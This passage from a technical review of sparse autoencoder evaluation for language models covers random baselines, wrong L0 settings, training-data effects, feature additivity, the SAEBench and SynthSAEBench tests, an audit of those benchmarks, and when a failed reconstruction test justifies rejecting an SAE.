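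|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 20 | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK | 100 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU | 100 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| TopK | 100 | 0.947 | 0.825 |

The first three SAEs are within 0.01 of one another on variance explained, but the TopK SAE recovers the features much better. The study attributes TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents for every input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find.

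### Random baselines on real models

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the same study asked whether trained SAEs beat SAEs that are partly random. It trained three kinds of baseline on Gemma-2-2B, each with 73,728 features:

- **Frozen Decoder:** the feature directions keep their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- **Soft-Frozen Decoder:** each direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start.
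- **Frozen Encoder:** the encoder's weights stay random, so training can change only each feature's threshold and its direction.

The study scored them on variance explained and on tests of the features themselves. Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature identifies a concept, such as the language of a text; guessing scores 0.5. RAVEL, a causal editing test, copies selected feature strengths from one word to another. Copying from "Tokyo" to "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The RAVEL score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

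These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12, with an L0 of 160:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In a fourth test, automated interpretation, a language model describes a feature from texts that activate it. A second model uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the Soft-Frozen Decoder scored 0.88, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

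The paper concludes that its three baselines match trained SAEs, but this is too strong for the Frozen Decoder and Frozen Encoder, which explain far less variance and do clearly worse at causal editing. The Soft-Frozen Decoder comes closest, but it is also the least random. It can learn a great deal, because its cosine limit of 0.8 lets each direction turn by up to 37° from its random starting point. A random direction in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so turning it 37° towards that feature raises the cosine between them to about 0.6. The best of 73,728 purely random directions would typically reach only about 0.09.

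The Frozen Decoder's good probing score is also less surprising given that probing uses only the strengths of features, which come from the encoder, and this baseline's encoder is fully trained. The Frozen Encoder is a harder test of probing. It scores 0.638, well above guessing, perhaps because, as the paper suggests, some of the tens of thousands of features will match any concept by chance.

An SAE that failed to train can score almost as high on causal editing as one that trained fully. On Llama-3-8B, one Frozen Decoder SAE explained 0% of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. Similar causal editing scores are therefore weak evidence that random features are as good as learned ones.

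The baselines show that an SAE can score respectably on these tests without having learned its features well. A researcher who reports a probing accuracy of 0.72 should also report that a partly random SAE gets 0.69.

### The wrong L0

An SAE with too low an L0 can reconstruct better with mixed features than with the true ones. *Sparse but Wrong* demonstrates this with five perpendicular features, each active on 40% of inputs, so that two are active on average. The researchers started an SAE at the correct solution but set its L0 to 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the SAE mixed a little of it into each of them, and when it tended not to occur with them, the SAE mixed in a negative amount. By the same logic, a feature for French poetry might acquire a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because the two rarely appear together.

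In a larger test with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained at the right L0 learned the features exactly. At an L0 of 18, it mixed some features but still learned many correctly. At an L0 of 5, every feature was wrong, yet its MSE was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true features and the same L0. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the SAE with the wrong features explained more than twice as much variance as the one with the true features.

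*Sparse but Wrong* also proposes a way to estimate a language model's true L0. Most features are absent from any given activation. If the features are unmixed, most of their directions should therefore be nearly perpendicular to the activation, while mixed features will overlap with it more. The method has three steps:

1. Subtract the decoder's offset from each of b activations, and take the dot product of the result with every feature direction.
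2. Sort all of these values from largest to smallest.
3. Read off the value at position n × b, where n is somewhat larger than any plausible L0.

The researcher repeats this for SAEs with different L0s and looks for the L0 with the lowest value. In the 50-feature test, the minimum was at the true L0 of 11. On Gemma-2-2B, sparse probing worked best at the L0 that the method selected. The paper argues that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. However, the artificial features were all perpendicular, and a language model's features probably overlap, so the minimum may be less trustworthy in a language model.

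### Features that depend on the amount of training data

If the reconstruction scores identified the right features, two SAEs with similar scores should have similar features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by training SAEs on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens and comparing them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. They used three language models and four SAE designs.

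Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million training tokens than with 500 million, and generally differed very little with 25 or 50 million. Ghosh and colleagues matched features one-to-one between SAEs, choosing the pairs that gave the highest total similarity. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of features had a strict match in the reference SAE after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Someone choosing the training budget by loss recovered could therefore have stopped at 5 million tokens and missed almost all the features that more data would have produced.

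The tests of individual features were no more reliable. Sparse probing scores hardly changed with the amount of training data, and automated interpretation sometimes gave higher scores to SAEs trained on less.

They also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data will converge on the same features, but only under two strong conditions. Training must find the best possible solution, and every best solution must contain the same features. The axis dictionary and its rotations show how the second condition can fail when there is no limit on sparsity.

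A mismatch with the reference SAE is weaker evidence of wrong features than a mismatch with the true features, because the 500-million-token reference may itself be wrong. The model may also have more true features than either SAE has room for. In that case, each SAE could find a different subset of them, but neither would describe the model completely.

### Predicting the effect of several features together

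Researchers often explain a behaviour with several features, and they may assume that the features' effects add up. Suppose two features carry the same information, so that deleting either one alone has no effect, but deleting both lowers accuracy by 10 points. Adding the separate effects would wrongly predict that deleting both changes nothing.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this matters. For each prompt, they took the 16 strongest features, subtracted random subsets of them from the original activation and recorded the model's response. They then fitted a formula that adds up a fixed effect for each feature. The additivity residual is the share of the variation in the response that this formula does not explain.

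To see whether reconstruction quality predicts this kind of failure, Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at one site in Gemma-3 1B. They looked at two kinds of mistake on subsets that the formula had not been fitted to. A sign error means predicting that the response will rise when it falls, or the reverse. Selection regret is the amount lost by choosing the subset with the best predicted response instead of the one that was really best. Across three behaviours, these were the rank correlations:

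| | With sign errors | With selection regret |
|---|---|---|
| FVU | −0.114 to −0.013 | 0.005 to 0.028 |
| Additivity residual | 0.269 to 0.430 | 0.199 to 0.235 |

FVU was therefore almost useless for judging how well the separate effects would predict the joint one. The comparison somewhat favours the additivity residual, because the residual and the mistakes come from the same subsets. The SAE's reconstruction error also stays in the activation throughout, so a high FVU cannot directly cause mistakes. But many researchers also leave the error in when they use SAE features, and a limit on FVU would not protect them from these mistakes.

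Ma and colleagues also found evidence in favour of SAEs. They rotated the 16 feature contributions into new directions with exactly the same sum. A reconstruction test can't distinguish the rotated contributions from the originals, for the same reason that it can't distinguish between rotations of the axis dictionary. The additivity residual, however, was lower for the learned features in all 18 combinations of model and behaviour, for example 0.02 against 0.12 for subject–verb agreement in Mistral-7B. The learned features evidently describe how the model uses that part of the activation better than an arbitrary choice of axes does.

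Adding up separate effects also worked well in most cases. Across the 18 combinations, the predicted and actual rankings of subsets had an average correlation of 0.978. This method worked much less well for steering, where researchers add feature directions to change a model's behaviour. With 16 steering directions in Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation was 0.587, and it rose to 0.779 when the formula included an extra effect for each pair.

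### Tests aimed at the features

*SAEBench* collects tests that look at features more directly, including probing, causal editing, automated interpretation and a measure of absorption. It also has two tests of whether an SAE keeps concepts apart:

- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** automates the test in which Marks and colleagues removed gender from a classifier of professions. It deletes the features most associated with gender and measures how much better the classifier then identifies professions.
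- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the features most associated with one class of text. This should harm the classifier for that class and leave the classifiers for other classes alone.

These tests can reverse a ranking based on reconstruction. Among SAEs with 65,000 features and an L0 of 20 to 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on SCR, TPP, causal editing and absorption, although they reconstructed slightly worse than other designs. *SAEBench* also trained SAEs on a version of Pythia-1B with random weights, which has learned no concepts. SAEs on the trained model generally scored much higher on every test except TPP, so most of the tests depend on something the model has learned.

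These tests share the limitation that a person has to choose the concepts. An SAE can score well by having features for professions and languages even if the base model uses different concepts.

Artificial data avoids this problem because the researcher knows every true feature. *SynthSAEBench* builds activations from 16,384 features and designs them to resemble a language model's. Some features are far more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if a general one is. The SAEs have only 4,096 features because SAEs for real models probably also have fewer features than the model does.

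On this data, reconstruction was a very poor guide to how well an SAE recovered the features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose features one at a time to fit whatever is still unexplained, explained the most variance but recovered the features poorly. Matryoshka SAEs recovered them best, despite poor reconstructions. When the researchers packed the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, Matching Pursuit SAEs explained more variance but recovered the features less well, apparently because they used accidental overlaps between features to improve the fit.

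No SAE recovered the features perfectly. The researchers also used F1, which penalises both false alarms and misses, to score how well each SAE feature's activity matched that of its closest true feature. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was present.

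*SynthSAEBench* is most useful for finding failures. Its features are straight directions that add together, the case SAEs are designed for, so a method that fails here is unlikely to work on a real model. Success is weaker evidence that a method will work on a real model, because real features may not be simple directions, and nobody knows how many there are or how strongly they are related.

### An audit of the benchmark

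Chanin used the artificial data to check the *SAEBench* tests. He took 35 SAEs of five designs, with known recovery scores, and measured how well each test ranked them. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect ranking.

| Test | Few features used | Many features used |
|---|---|---|
| Probing for single true features | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of true features | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.60 |
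| SCR | 0.65 | −0.64 |

"Few" means 1 feature for probing and 10 for the others, and "many" means 16 for probing and 500 for the others. At its usual setting of 10 features, TPP had no relation to recovery. SCR looks reasonable at 10, but at 500 the worse SAEs scored higher. Chanin also built a perfect SAE, with the true directions and strengths, and even at 10 features its SCR score was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

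On real activations from Gemma-2-2B, both SCR and TPP scores fell during training when the tests deleted 500 features, as if training made the SAEs worse. Chanin recommends against using either test. These results weaken the evidence from *SAEBench* that Matryoshka SAEs have better features, though *SynthSAEBench* independently supports the same conclusion. They also weaken one of Karvonen's results, because SCR was the test on which the fine-tuned SAEs did worse.

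Probing tracked true quality best, but with 16 features, a high probing threshold would pass almost every trained SAE. Nearly all of them identified single true features with over 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. The audit could not check automated interpretation or causal editing this way because both need real text.

Chanin also measured noise by running each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. Two SAEs, each tested once, need to differ by at least this much before the difference is reliable:

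| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Causal editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Probing with 5 features, 113 datasets | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Automated interpretation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing with 1 feature, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| TPP, deleting 50 features | 0.094 | 0.083 |

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found a gap of 0.029 in probing accuracy between the fully trained SAE and the Frozen Decoder, which would be too small to trust from single runs. The paper used three seeds, which helps, but its test may still have been too noisy to detect real differences in some of the cases it reports as matches. Probing on 113 datasets instead of 5 would be a better way to look for those differences.

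### Agreement across seeds

A researcher can also train a second SAE with a different random seed and trust only the features that appear in both. This requires no list of concepts, and it can show where good reconstruction doesn't determine which features an SAE learns. For example, Delisle and Tan made GPT-2's most important features far more repeatable with almost no change in reconstruction.

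A feature that appears in only one SAE deserves suspicion, but appearing in all of them doesn't prove that a feature is right, because the SAEs could share a mistake. The axis dictionary would agree with itself perfectly, since nothing about it is random. Mistakes that the training objective rewards should also recur. In *Sparse but Wrong*, the correlations between features determined which ones the SAE mixed, so another seed on the same data would probably mix them similarly. Absorption should recur too, because it lowers L0 whatever the seed.

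Varying the L0 as well as the seed is a stronger check. If a feature is a mixture created by too low an L0, it should change as the L0 approaches the right value, while a correct feature is less likely to change.

### When a failed test is a good reason to reject an SAE

The case for reconstruction and accuracy tests is that a correct SAE should pass them. If an SAE contains every feature active in an activation and gets their strengths right, adding up the features, each scaled by its strength, must give back the activation. A large error therefore means some features are missing, mixed together or badly scaled.

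These tests are also unusually precise. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than partly random ones in all 30 comparisons. Probing found a significant difference in 21 comparisons, and causal editing in 20. Only 7 of Chanin's 34 measures reliably distinguished the four similar SAE variants in the audit, and 4 of those 7 were reconstruction measures.

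The argument fails if the SAE has too few active features, as in the 50-feature test at an L0 of 5, or too few features in total. A dictionary that correctly learns 4,096 of the 16,384 true features leaves out whatever the other 12,288 contribute, and a dictionary of mixtures may reconstruct better. In either case, a poor score could mean that the SAE is too small or too sparse, even though its features are right.

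A large error is also a poor reason to reject an SAE if the researcher needs only one of its features and other experiments on the original model confirm what that feature does.

Where none of these exceptions applies, setting a minimum score is safer than ranking SAEs by score. An SAE that explains 20% of the variance at a high L0 has probably failed, but one that explains 90% doesn't necessarily have better features than one that explains 85%, as the Matching Pursuit and Matryoshka SAEs showed.

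Random baselines can set the minimum. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* recommends training all three baselines with the same data and settings as the new SAE, using several seeds where possible, and comparing them with the SAE on each measure separately. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160, the Frozen Decoder baseline explained 57% of the variance. An SAE that explained 60% there would have gained very little from learning its feature directions, so a researcher could reject it without inspecting its features.
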